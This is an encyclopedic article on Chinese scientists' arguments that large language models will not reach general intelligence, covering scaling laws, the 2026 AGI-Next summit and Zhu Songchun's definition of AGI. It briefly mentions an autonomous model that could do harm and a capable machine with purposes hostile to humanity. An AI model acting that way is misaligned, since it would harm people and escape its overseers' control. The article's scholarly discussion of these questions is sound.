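# Chinese critiques holding that large language models are not a path to general intelligence

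## The people, institutions and systems in the dispute

Large language models are neural networks trained first to predict text, then to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such system to reach a mass public, in November 2022. Since then, several leading Chinese scientists and philosophers have argued that these models will not become generally intelligent, however large they get. The most persistent is Zhu Songchun (Song-Chun Zhu in his English publications), a computer scientist at Peking University who founded and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu holds that a general intelligence needs to have its own values, understand causes and live in a physical and social world, and his institute is building agents based on that view.

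### How a language model is made

Training begins with prediction. Engineers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At each position in the text the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The quantity it drives down, called the loss, is the average

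L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text supplies its own answers.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (智源), a different institute from BIGAI, applied the method beyond text by cutting images and video into tokens as well and training a model called Emu3 to predict the next one. Emu3 performed about as well as specialised models at generating images, interpreting pictures and making video, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *北京產大模型 給AI萬能學習法* when *Nature* published the work in early 2026.

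After this stage, a network does little more than continue text, so companies train it further, starting with sample answers. People then compare pairs of the network's own answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers as people would, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. More recently, developers have also trained models on large numbers of problems with checkable results, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a test. The model writes out many attempts, including intermediate steps, and training makes the steps that led to a correct result more probable. Zhu calls language models "data-driven" because, he says, their behaviour comes from statistical patterns in training data. This label fits the prediction stage well but fits the later stage less well, because there the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts.

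Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and running it in a loop. The model outputs a command, a program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model outputs the next command, until the task ends. In ordinary use, a person supplies the task and the model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

People in the industry tend to see these stages as steps in a single progression. According to 聯合新聞網's *MiniMax副總裁：未來1-2年模型 會「自主參與設計」自己下一代版本* (2026), Xue Zizhao, a vice-president of the Chinese company MiniMax, listed five stages in April 2026: answering simple questions, reasoning step by step, planning and finishing tasks as an agent, inventing, and running a whole organisation as a chief executive does. He expected progress from the third stage to the fifth to be very fast. Xue also heads MiniMax's capital-markets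 work, so he had reason to sound confident, but his account fairly represents the view Zhu denies.

### What scaling means

Scaling means improving a model by adding data, parameters and computing power while leaving its basic design alone. The idea rests on a measured regularity. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as each of the three grows. For the number of parameters N, with enough data, the curve is roughly

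L ∝ N^(−0.076),

so that a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16 per cent lower. Each further cut of that size costs another factor of ten.

This law describes the loss, a measure of how well a model guesses the next token. The claim that general intelligence lies at the end of the curve goes further, and Zhu disputes it. In a July 2026 interview with the Tencent Technology reporter 晓静 (2026), *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (the title warns China's AI industry against "Musk faith"), he objected to the view that more data, parameters and computing power are sufficient for general intelligence. He compared it to a student who obtains many exam papers in advance but never builds up a structure of knowledge or an ability to think.

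Few developers now rely on size alone, as the second stage of training shows. 晓静 notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic see plenty of room for progress in better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with images and sound. 晓静 adds that leading Chinese firms generally accept that large models are not the end point of general intelligence, but call them the most efficient tool and commercial route available now. Much of the current programme would therefore be unaffected if pure scaling were refuted.

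Scaling has enthusiasts in China as well as the United States, and Zhu was in the minority at home before he became a critic of American work. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found months before ChatGPT that compute-intensive "big data" methods already drew most of the resources and attention in China, as they did elsewhere. In 2021 Baidu and the state-backed Pengcheng Lab announced a language model with 260 billion parameters. Alibaba announced one with a trillion that June and one with ten trillion five months later, and said it wanted the world's leading AGI model.

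### The term 通用人工智能

AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence", and the usual Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). In the Chinese term, 通用 ("general" or "all-purpose") modifies the whole phrase 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), whereas "general" in the English term modifies "intelligence".

Hannas and colleagues base an argument on that word order. They say "AGI" has become so tied to human cognition, and to human attributes such as emotion, consciousness and morality, that the term is no longer useful. In the hundreds of documents they examined, the Chinese term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match human intelligence by some measure, fall short of it or exceed it. They prefer "general AI" in English and point to BIGAI's own English name, which puts "General" before "Artificial Intelligence". CSET's translators took a similar approach to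 an interview Zhu gave to the state-run news service's financial site. The translation, Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, uses "general purpose AI" throughout and includes a note that Chinese writers usually mean breadth of capability, not a likeness to human thought.

How 通用人工智能 is translated can decide whether language models count as a path to it. Hannas and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, as an example of AI moving from narrow to wide application. If the term means only widely applicable AI, language models are plainly on the way to it, and perhaps there already. Zhu means something much more demanding. He told Yuan that general AI must align with human logical thinking and that the inner representations of robots and digital humans should be equivalent to those of people. He wants value-driven agents, and he often writes "AGI" in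 his Chinese texts. Whatever the term means in wider Chinese usage, "general intelligence" conveys his meaning better than "general purpose AI".

### Zhu Songchun and his institutions

Zhu spent nearly three decades in American universities before he became a public figure in China. Lecture slides titled *小时浅谈人工智能* outline his career. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China from 1986 to 1991, already hoping for a theory that would unify the phenomena of intelligence as physicists hope to unify the forces. From 1992 he applied probability and statistics to AI at Harvard under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to computer vision. He later became professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

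In 2004 he set up the Lotus Hill institute in Hubei, a private non-profit body that, according to the slides, led the world's earliest large-scale data annotation. He later became a critic of big data; the slides date his change of mind to 2010, when he turned to cognitive science and common-sense reasoning. From that year until 2021 he led two successive multi-university teams studying how machines could understand scenes and events, under MURI, a US Department of Defense grant programme.

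Zhu moved back to China in 2020. Few of his peers did the same. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions and only ten at Chinese companies or universities. Peking University made Zhu dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he is also dean of its School of Intelligence Science. He also founded BIGAI, which describes its work as searching for a unified theory of AI, building realistic simulations and using AI models to illuminate Chinese culture. Its best-known product is Tongtong, a simulated child-like agent.

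Zhu also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members make proposals on national policy but pass no laws. His case against language models is therefore partly an argument about where China should spend its money, and the institute he directs would gain if the state agreed with him. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside his own group, and there is little such evidence on how well his alternative works. 晓静 writes that Tongtong has yet to prove itself commercially and leaves open whether Zhu's approach shows foresight or is an untested academic bet.

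### Small data, big task: the parrot and the crow

Zhu set out his position for a general audience in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, while he was still at UCLA. He published it in Chinese as an essay, 浅谈人工智能：现状、任务、构架与统一 ("A brief discussion of artificial intelligence: present state, tasks, architecture and unification"), through the WeChat account 视觉求索. The essay runs to more than 60,000 characters, according to HackerNoon's *The Beauty of Human Learning & Intelligence*. In the English edition, *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, the chapter on the field's goals is titled "A Revelation from a Crow".

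The chapter contrasts a parrot with a crow. A parrot can repeat a sentence after hearing it often enough, but it cannot connect the words to the objects, people and situations they stand for. Zhu put the chatbots of the time in the same class. The crow, a wild bird in a Japanese city, finds nuts it cannot crack, so it drops them on a road for cars to crush. Because traffic makes it dangerous to fetch the pieces, it moves to a pedestrian crossing, waits on a wire above until the signal stops the cars, and then flies down to eat. Driven by hunger and without training on labelled examples, the crow worked out from a handful of observations how cars, nuts and signals affect one another. It did this with a brain far smaller than a human one and on a tiny fraction of the power.

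Zhu drew on the birds to contrast two ways of doing research. Under "big data, small task", researchers choose one narrow function, such as recognising faces, gather a very large set of labelled examples, and train a system that does only that. Under "small data, big task", they give an agent a whole situation to deal with. The agent has to perceive, infer causes and intentions, plan and act. It must also get by on few examples, which is possible because it can apply the same underlying knowledge to many tasks. Zhu still recommended this paradigm, in those words, in his 2025 interview with Yuan.

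The crow's existence shows that such an agent is possible, but it shows less about how to build one. Evolution shaped the crow's brain over millions of years, and one can count that history as a very large body of data that the individual bird did not have to collect. Zhu can answer that this is his point, since the crow inherits an architecture and a set of drives that no amount of text would supply. The anecdote cannot settle whether text can supply a substitute, which is an empirical question.

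The slogan "big data, small task" described most of the field accurately in 2017, but it is now out of date. Present-day language models learn from far more data than Zhu had in view then, but a single model can translate, program, solve mathematics problems and operate software. "Big data, many tasks" would be more accurate, so Zhu's objection now depends less on how many tasks a system performs than on where its tasks come from and whether it understands them.

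### What Zhu has said since ChatGPT

Zhu told 晓静 that he was already saying in the winter of 2022–23, when enthusiasm for ChatGPT was new, that language models would not lead naturally to AGI. In early 2024 he compared the approach to trying to reach the moon by climbing Everest, a comparison journalists still repeat. Each step brings the climber measurably closer to the moon, but nobody can get there by climbing. The comparison assumes, without showing, that language models have a limit and that this limit is far below general intelligence.

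On 11 January 2025 Zhu gave a keynote at the New Year forum of Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. In the accompanying interview with Yuan, he called it a misconception that general AI is simply big data plus big compute plus large models. He dismissed the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, in which Chinese firms rushed out rival chatbots, as mostly imitation, and argued that the United States had used the story of insurmountable data and chip requirements to undermine confidence elsewhere. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that appeared to rival ChatGPT with a fraction of the computing power. BIGAI's 2025 feature *AI gets a mind of its own*, whose Chinese text ends with a notice of support from BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute, presents this as welcome news for Zhu. The release supported his view that American spending is no barrier,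 but DeepSeek's system is itself a large language model, so its success is evidence that training can be cheaper, not that small data is enough.

The same year Zhu published a book, 《为机器立心》, whose title means roughly "giving machines a heart" or "a mind", since 心 can mean either. The title adapts a famous line by the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai about giving heaven and earth a heart. In the book, Zhu compares a language model to the philosophers' "brain in a vat", which can talk but whose words have no real connection to the world.

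On 19 July 2026 he spoke for an hour at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there since 2019. The text, published the next day as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), lists three misjudgments that he thinks marketing has used to attract investment: that a large model is already AGI or a few steps short of it, that scale will bring AGI about, and that AI may exterminate humanity. He attributes the fear of extermination largely to start-ups advertising their own power, though he grants that safety and regulation matter. He had already mocked predictions of doom in the 2017 essay, before the companies he now blames existed.

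Zhu told the audience that the recent turbulence in technology shares bore out the doubts he had raised in January 2025. Falling share prices are evidence about what investors paid for the technology, but they are weak evidence about what it can become. Zhu himself makes a similar distinction in his interview with 晓静, where he agrees that language models are useful for conversation, writing and help with code but insists that usefulness does not make them AGI. By the same reasoning, their commercial success would not refute him. His position could be refuted by the failure of a prediction he makes in the same interview, that the abilities of these models will not generalise reliably in open environments without stable representations of the world, causal mechanisms, goals of their own and judgments of value.

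## Four claims made under the name "not a path to general intelligence"

Chinese scientists who say that language models are not a path to general intelligence do not all mean the same thing. Their statements contain four separate claims, and evidence against one can leave the others untouched:

- The scaling claim: more data, parameters and computing power will not be enough without some further change.
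- The component claim: a language model can be one part of a general intelligence, but it needs a body, physical models or structured knowledge as well.
- The architecture claim: the design itself is wrong, and researchers will have to build another.
- The narrative claim: the promise of general intelligence from ever larger models is a story that serves investors and American strategy.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for CSET, collects many of the earlier statements. It quotes remarks made between October 2022 and July 2024, and several of the speakers have said something different since.

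### Scaling alone is not enough

Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua University and the founder of Zhipu, one of China's leading model companies. In March 2024 he said that the scaling law was far from exhausted but did not guarantee general intelligence. He said much the same on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu co-hosted. Zhipu would keep scaling, he said, but it would also look for paradigms that nobody has discovered yet. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the transcript.

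His argument was mostly about cost. He said a developer who increases training data from 10 terabytes to 30, then 100, still gains something but may spend one or two billion on very little. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, also still brought small gains. In both ChinaTalk's translation and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence but granted that it brings gains. He proposed judging models by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources spent.

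OpenAI's 2020 scaling law quantifies the diminishing returns from adding parameters. The reduction in loss from one extra parameter is proportional to N^(−1.076), where N is the number of parameters, so in a model ten times as large each added parameter reduces the loss by about a twelfth as much. Tang wants a similar ratio for intelligence, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence to use as the numerator. The measure also suits a company with fewer chips than its American rivals.

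Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, disagreed with Tang about reinforcement learning on the same panel. He thought the method was still at an early stage because developers had not yet fully scaled the computing power used for it. The two men ran comparable programmes but read the same evidence differently, which suggests that the returns were hard to measure even for insiders.

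Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory of cognitive neuroscience at Beijing Normal University, put the scaling claim more bluntly in July 2024. He said that researchers who hype large models and think only of going from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions will not achieve true intelligence.

Anyone who holds only the scaling claim can still expect general intelligence soon. Tang told the summit he was very confident that a major new paradigm would emerge in 2026, from continual learning, memory or combining senses, and he hoped Zhipu would find it.

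### Language models as one component

Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, named three problems with language models in June 2024. They compute inefficiently, they do not truly understand the physical world, and they have trouble with boundaries, meaning where one token ends and the next begins. The last problem is worse in Chinese, which puts no spaces between words. Zhang wanted to keep the models but combine them with the first principles of physics, or with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between named things.

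Xu Bo, director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming, director of the academy's centre for brain science, published a joint article in October 2023. They expected a body and interaction with an environment to help language models grow towards general intelligence. They also wrote that artificial networks get bigger by adding neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules.

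Their most radical suggestion was to change how the models learn. Developers train language models by backpropagation, which traces an error in the output back through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes a great deal of computing power. Xu and Pu thought that rules closer to biology could improve backpropagation or even replace it. Under one such rule, the strength of a connection changes according to the relative timing of the pulses in the two neurons it joins. Other rules govern how long a change lasts, as in animals' short-term and long-term memory. A network that learned this way would still be a large network trained on data, but "improved language model" would be a loose description of it.

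Other critics list faults without saying whether to repair the models or replace them. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University in Shanghai, named four in April 2024: language models use too much data and computing power, lose old abilities when they learn new ones ("catastrophic forgetting"), are weak at reasoning, and do not detect their own errors or identify the causes. A person could accept all four and hold either the component claim or the architecture claim.

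If the component claim is right, how soon general intelligence could come depends on which part is missing. Engineers can quickly connect a model to a database or a physics simulator, but building a robot that learns from its own movements is much more work. The claim is also hard to refute, because its supporters can credit the additions if an extended language model succeeds and ask for more additions if it fails. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the proposed part, on tasks the claim's supporters had chosen beforehand.

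### The architecture is wrong

Zhu Songchun makes the architecture claim, though some of his statements make only the scaling claim. In remarks to the Chinese science press in 2023 and 2024, he said that continuing to enlarge existing models cannot produce general intelligence. Taken alone, this is the scaling claim, and Tang could agree with it. Zhu went further by saying that the models were uninterpretable by nature, were liable to leak data, had no cognitive architecture (an organised set of parts for functions such as perceiving, remembering and planning), and lacked causal and mathematical reasoning. He concluded that they could not lead to general intelligence.

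Two of these faults, opacity and leaking training data, do not support the conclusion. They may make a system unfit for a bank or a hospital, but it could still be generally intelligent, and human brains are opaque too. The argument therefore depends on the missing architecture and on causal reasoning, and so on the unstated premise that a network without a designed cognitive architecture cannot develop an equivalent one in training. Huang Tiejun now denies that premise.

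Zeng Yi, who directs a laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence at the Institute of Automation, wants a different replacement. He is building a platform from spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses and carry information in their timing. In October 2022 he said that people can achieve truly meaningful and beneficial AI only by mirroring the structure and mechanisms of the brain and the mechanisms of evolution. ChatGPT came out the following month, so he was describing a research programme, not judging the systems now in dispute. He was also discussing which AI would be worth having, which is a different question from which AI could become general.

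In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, the philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐) argues on ethical grounds for a different approach from that of language models. He writes that a well-behaved system should protect harmless preconceptions that reflect cultural diversity and filter out harmful prejudices. He defines a prejudice as a preconception that an agent keeps even in the face of striking counterexamples. In his view, models such as DeepSeek's go wrong here because they rest on behaviourist assumptions, which attend to outward behaviour. He wants separate cognitive modules whose interaction would let a system detect its own stubbornness. His argument is about alignment with human values, and one could accept it while expecting language models to become very capable.

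The architecture claim is also made outside China. In March 2024, Shen Xiangyang (Harry Shum), a former executive vice-president of Microsoft, endorsed the view that developing ChatGPT along its present route will never bring real intelligence. He credited this view to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Critics who share it disagree about what should come next. Zhu is working on agents with built-in values, while Zeng is working on spiking networks.

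If the architecture claim is right, rapid progress in language models does not in itself bring general intelligence closer. General intelligence could then come soon only if a rival design were close to completion, or if language models proved good enough as research tools to help build their own replacement. If the scaling claim or the component claim is right, today's models are an unfinished version of general intelligence, and each year of work on them brings it closer.

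### A story that serves capital and strategy

In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, Zhu presented his version of the narrative claim as a chain of causes. As the story of insurmountable data and chip requirements spreads, the share prices of American technology giants rise, while people and firms elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital then flows to the United States, where it funds research and industrial upgrading, and the technological gap widens. Zhu blamed Chinese social-media accounts for spreading the story and advised China to follow the principle "you do you, and I'll do me".

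The chain has a weak point: if the money that the story attracts does widen the technological gap, it is buying progress that matters and helping to make the story true. Zhu can reply that this progress is in the wrong direction, but that reply assumes the architecture claim. The charge that the narrative is self-serving therefore adds no independent support to that claim.

Two months later, on 29 March 2025, he criticized China's own AI sector at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology showcase in Beijing. He said the sector was exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, according to the China Media Project, an independent group that studies Chinese media. *‘Giving machines a heart’: China urged to dig deeper in AI development* (Cai, 2025) reported that he warned of "chaotic investment" and called for breakthroughs in theory and philosophy instead of following Western paths.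 By July 2026 he was also blaming marketing for the belief that scale would bring general intelligence.

Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, criticises AI hype without bringing in geopolitics. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes him as saying that people take isolated successes, generalise them without regard to context, and so promise too much. He is criticising an inference, which can be checked case by case. Fu also cites Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, who said in April 2025 that large models still had a significant gap to close before they could serve as production tools. By the following January, that judgment seemed out of date, at least for software. Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent and formerly of OpenAI, told AGI-Next that coding models had already reshaped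 the computer industry, though he admitted to exaggerating slightly.

Fu's remaining example is Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu. In November 2023, Li called the repeated development of foundation models a tremendous waste of social resources and said that developers should build applications on a small number of them. Baidu makes a foundation model, so it had an interest in there being fewer competing ones.

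Wang (2026), a senior expert at the research institute of Tencent, one of the competing companies, makes a point close to Zhu's in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*. He argues that once storytellers have set the direction, everyone else can only compete to go faster in that direction. Capital may well have crowded out other approaches in this way. But a self-serving story that helps companies raise money can still turn out to be true. The narrative claim is about where the money goes and how long it lasts, so someone who expects language models to become generally intelligent could accept it.

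### How many Chinese scientists agree

Hannas and colleagues went beyond public remarks and searched the academic literature for papers from 2021 or later, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both general intelligence and large language models. CSET's database of scholarly literature yielded 35, and a web search, mostly of Chinese research sites, yielded 43 more. The lead analyst excluded 15 of these 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on weaknesses that keep large models from becoming general.

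The 24 papers show that the scepticism goes beyond speeches. Tang, Zhang Yaqin, Xu Bo, Zhu and Zeng are among the authors, and the topics include failures of reasoning, false statements, lack of a body and weak social understanding. The papers cannot show what proportion of Chinese researchers are sceptical, because the team selected papers that address the models' problems, collected no comparable set by people who expect the models to succeed, and gave no total for Chinese work on language models. A researcher who builds such models without writing about general intelligence would not appear in the collection.

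Not all 24 papers are critiques in the sense Zhu intends. One is about fine-tuning large models efficiently, another is about adapting them to specialised subjects, and a third describes a photonic chip. Engineers fix faults in designs they believe in, so work on a weakness is at most evidence for the scaling or component claim. The sample also leans towards Beijing and Zhu's own school. Beijing institutions account for 57 of the 75 affiliations the team counted, or 76 per cent. Zhu's institute accounts for ten, and Zhu is a listed author of six of the 24 papers.

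The study reasonably concludes only that an influential part of China's AI community shares the doubts of Western critics and seeks other routes. It also recommends that the US government fund alternatives to language models, and a Chinese lead in those alternatives would strengthen the case for doing so.

Outside observers disagree about how widespread the doubts are. In November 2025, Fu called scepticism about large models the prevailing consensus. His evidence was a survey by Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers, published on 12 March 2023, in which most experts took a negative view of language-model development. He knew of no later survey, and he acknowledges in a footnote that this one appeared before the first Chinese chatbot and that some respondents may have changed their minds since. A column in the Taipei Times (2025), which cited Zhu's speech, called cautious voices like his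 a rare break from the broader narrative, but it was not based on a later survey either.

Official documents suggest support for several approaches. The Beijing city government's May 2023 measures on general AI contain five items on developing the technology. Four concern large models' algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth calls for new paths, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, said that China must explore general AI in multiple ways. A government that wanted general intelligence but did not know which approach would work would spend this way, so the spending does not show whether officials accept the architecture claim.

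### The 2026 summit and Huang Tiejun's change of emphasis

The AGI-Next speakers were also a selected group, but with the opposite bias. Most ran model programmes at companies, and the host, Zhipu, had just listed its shares in Hong Kong. In ChinaTalk's translation, none of the speakers called language models a dead end.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, treated the approach as one that works and can be improved. He expected better agents to come from extracting more learning from each token of training data and handling longer stretches of text at once. Yao saw no sign that progress in models for business use was slowing. He said their makers were steadily enlarging them and then training them further on real tasks, without much radical innovation. He shared one of Zhu's complaints, that Chinese researchers prefer problems already proven solvable to open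 ones such as long-term memory, but he drew no conclusion from it about the technology.

Lin wanted models that respond to their surroundings and decide for themselves what to do, a quality that Zhu says language models lack. Present models, Lin said, wait for a person's instruction. He also warned that a model acting on its own could do harm, which worried him more than a model saying the wrong thing. Zhu would build a new kind of agent to get this independence, but Lin thought that making existing models more capable, for example through scaling, could achieve it.

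The strongest doubts on the panel came from Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that large models cannot prove their own correctness, so false statements may never disappear entirely. The theorem is about what formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and humans cannot guarantee their own correctness either, so it is not an argument against language models in particular. He also objected that errors compound when agents work in a chain. If every step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, a run of 250 steps would succeed about 8 per cent of the time (0.99^250 ≈ 0.08). Yang Zhilin said that his company's K2 model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a task, which would be of little use unless the model made mistakes less often than in this example or repaired most of them. ChinaTalk's summary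 of Yang Zhilin's talk gives no success rate.

Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, closed the summit by dividing machines that act as subjects into three levels. He said that machines that act usefully already exist, that machines that can bear responsibility do not exist and would be very difficult to make, and that conscious machines are what people fear most. He did not say whether language models could move from one level to the next.

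Huang Tiejun's position has changed most. He founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and is now its chairman, and CSET also lists him as vice-dean of the Peking University institute where Zhu is dean. In June 2023 he named three routes to general intelligence: information models built from big data, embodied models trained by reinforcement, and brain emulation. He described what emerges in language models as static, because it comes from a fixed body of data. In July 2024 he still believed the scaling laws would continue to hold, but said models would also need to take in several kinds of sensory information in real time.

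In 2026, after *Nature* published his academy's work on Emu3, Huang Tiejun told an interviewer that researchers had found the path to general intelligence: a transformer, the standard network design for language models, trained to predict the next token. He said general intelligence already exists to a certain extent, if it means performing a wide variety of tasks. If it requires self-awareness, he said, the question is open or the answer is no. He rejected the view that scaling is reaching its limits. In his opinion, only language data has run short, and researchers could train models with the same method on experimental measurements, down to the behaviour of molecules, for as long as people can collect them. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* gives the interview in English.

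Huang also answered Zhu's premise about architecture. He said that before 2018 people designed intelligence piece by piece, with almost godlike control over the logic of their systems. Since then, he said, they have grown it from data and can study its principles afterwards, as aerodynamics matured after the Wright brothers flew. He admitted that he used to think a theory had to come first. The comparison supports building before understanding, but it doesn't show that large language models will lead to general intelligence. The Wrights could see that their aeroplane was flying, whereas Zhu and Huang disagree about what would count as general intelligence.

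Huang's position has changed less than the headline suggests. He still says that text and images from the internet are not enough and still wants data from the physical world. In 2023 he proposed combining three routes, and in 2026 he proposes feeding new kinds of data into one of them. He now rejects the architecture claim outright and keeps the scaling claim only for models that learn from language alone.

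Each of these scientists recommends something close to his own institution's work. Zeng's laboratory works on brain-like networks, Pu's centre studies the brain, Zhu's institute builds value-driven agents, Tang's company Zhipu sells large models, and Huang's academy trained Emu3. Huang says the academy has relatively stable funding, unlike a university team, and can test ideas that companies will not yet pay for, so his claim that a path has already been found is also a reason to keep funding the academy. The match does not prove that interest shaped these opinions, since people may work on a method because they already believe in it. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Tang's admission, on his own company's stage, that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening.

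### Whether the target still exists

By 2026 the systems on sale were no longer pure text predictors. Tang told the summit that users had found Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model could not write a working version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Zhipu improved the model by collecting many programming environments, letting it act in them, and training it on results that a program could verify. Lin's team enabled Qwen models to read images so that an agent could see a computer screen. He admitted that the models picked out fine detail better than he could but confused left with right. TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* describes a similar shift across the whole field, from base models to reasoning models and agents, and from text to systems that combine several kinds of data.

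Critics can respond that they meant a network that only predicts text. The scaling claim is then probably true, but hardly any leading developer still bets on such a network. Critics can also widen the target to every system that grew out of language models. Hannas and colleagues do this in a note, stating that adding images, video and audio changes a model's inputs and outputs without fundamentally increasing its intelligence. They offer no evidence for this, and it is one of the main points in dispute. Huang claims the opposite for Emu3.5, a later version of his academy's model, which he says began to predict physical dynamics and causal relations as its makers enlarged it.

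Some of the older objections still apply after the changes in training. Zheng had complained of catastrophic forgetting, and almost two years later Tang still counted memory and continual learning among the things that people do far better than large models. It is less clear whether these objections apply to products that keep learning after release. Yao pointed out that the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, retrain their model on users' data every few hours. He called this an early sign of self-learning, so far limited to a narrow setting.

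The architecture claim can therefore still be made against today's models, provided that its supporters say which features they object to. These models still run on transformers, and their makers still set their parameters by training on data, without building in a system of values or causes by hand. Suppose a company trained a robot purely by predicting the next token of text, video and movement, and it handled unfamiliar situations as well as a person does. Huang would be right about the path. Zhang Yaqin would be right that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, and partly right about the remedy. Zhu could say that he had always insisted on a body and a physical world, but he would have to give up the claim that such a machine needs a different architecture.

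## What counts as general intelligence: unlimited tasks and self-set goals

Zhu Songchun sets a stricter standard for general intelligence than Huang Tiejun, for whom it means performing a wide variety of tasks. In Zhu's view, a generally intelligent agent can take on an unlimited range of tasks, and it finds those tasks for itself because its values make some things worth doing. By that standard, a system that acts only when a user asks falls short, however well it answers.

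### Four traits of a general agent

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, spelled the definition out. Because researchers held contradictory views of general intelligence, they chose to describe its characteristics instead of proposing a rule. They gave four:

- Unlimited tasks: the agent can perform an infinite number of tasks in a changing physical and social world. They add that this does not mean it can do anything at all, like Superman.
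- Task generation: in a given situation, the agent comes up with new tasks that nobody defined for it.
- A value system: some outcomes matter more to the agent than others, and this drives its choice of tasks.
- A world model: the agent has an internal representation of the real world, including physical laws and social norms, which guides what it does.

They explain how the traits fit together by comparing them to building with Lego. The world model contains the types of brick and the ways they connect. The value system determines what to build, such as a castle. Task generation supplies the steps, such as which brick to add next. They write that evolution gave living things their first values, survival and reproduction, and that humans later developed others, such as honesty, beauty and courage.

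"Unlimited tasks" describes what the agent can do, while the other traits describe what makes this possible. Zhu treats them that way in his July 2026 prediction that language models will not generalise reliably in open environments because they lack those traits. A system that coped with any situation but had no goals of its own would show that he was wrong about what generality requires. But if having one's own goals is part of what "general intelligence" means, that system would not qualify, and no experiment could show that he was wrong.

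The list has changed in later papers that Zhu co-wrote. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) names five features: infinite tasks, self-driven task generation, value alignment, causal understanding and embodiment. The 2023 list requires an agent to have "a value system" of some kind, but "value alignment" requires its values to match people's. A very capable machine with purposes hostile to humanity could meet the first requirement but not the second.

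In *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (2026), He, Fang and colleagues define general intelligence as a learning process in which an agent's cognitive architecture, skills and values develop together. This definition is harder to meet for a system whose parameters stay fixed during use.

### Why no list of tasks is long enough

Ma and colleagues require unlimited tasks because they think any finite number would be arbitrary. Suppose that a system counted as generally intelligent once it could do N tasks. If an agent that can do N tasks is not generally intelligent, they see no reason why it should become so by completing one more. Peng and colleagues make the same point with numbers: if 100 tasks are not enough, 101 will not be either. The argument has three steps:

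1. Being able to do one task does not make an agent generally intelligent.
2. If being able to do N tasks does not make it generally intelligent, being able to do N + 1 does not either.
3. Therefore no finite number of tasks is enough.

This is the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. That conclusion is false, even though no particular grain makes the difference. The same reasoning leads to the false conclusions that no child ever grows up, since no single day turns a child into an adult, and that a person who acquired abilities one at a time would never become generally intelligent. The argument does show that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that is true of many useful categories.

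A system can do infinitely many tasks without being generally intelligent. A pocket calculator with unlimited memory, for example, could add infinitely many pairs of numbers. General intelligence depends on how much the tasks differ from one another and from anything in the system's training, which counting them doesn't measure.

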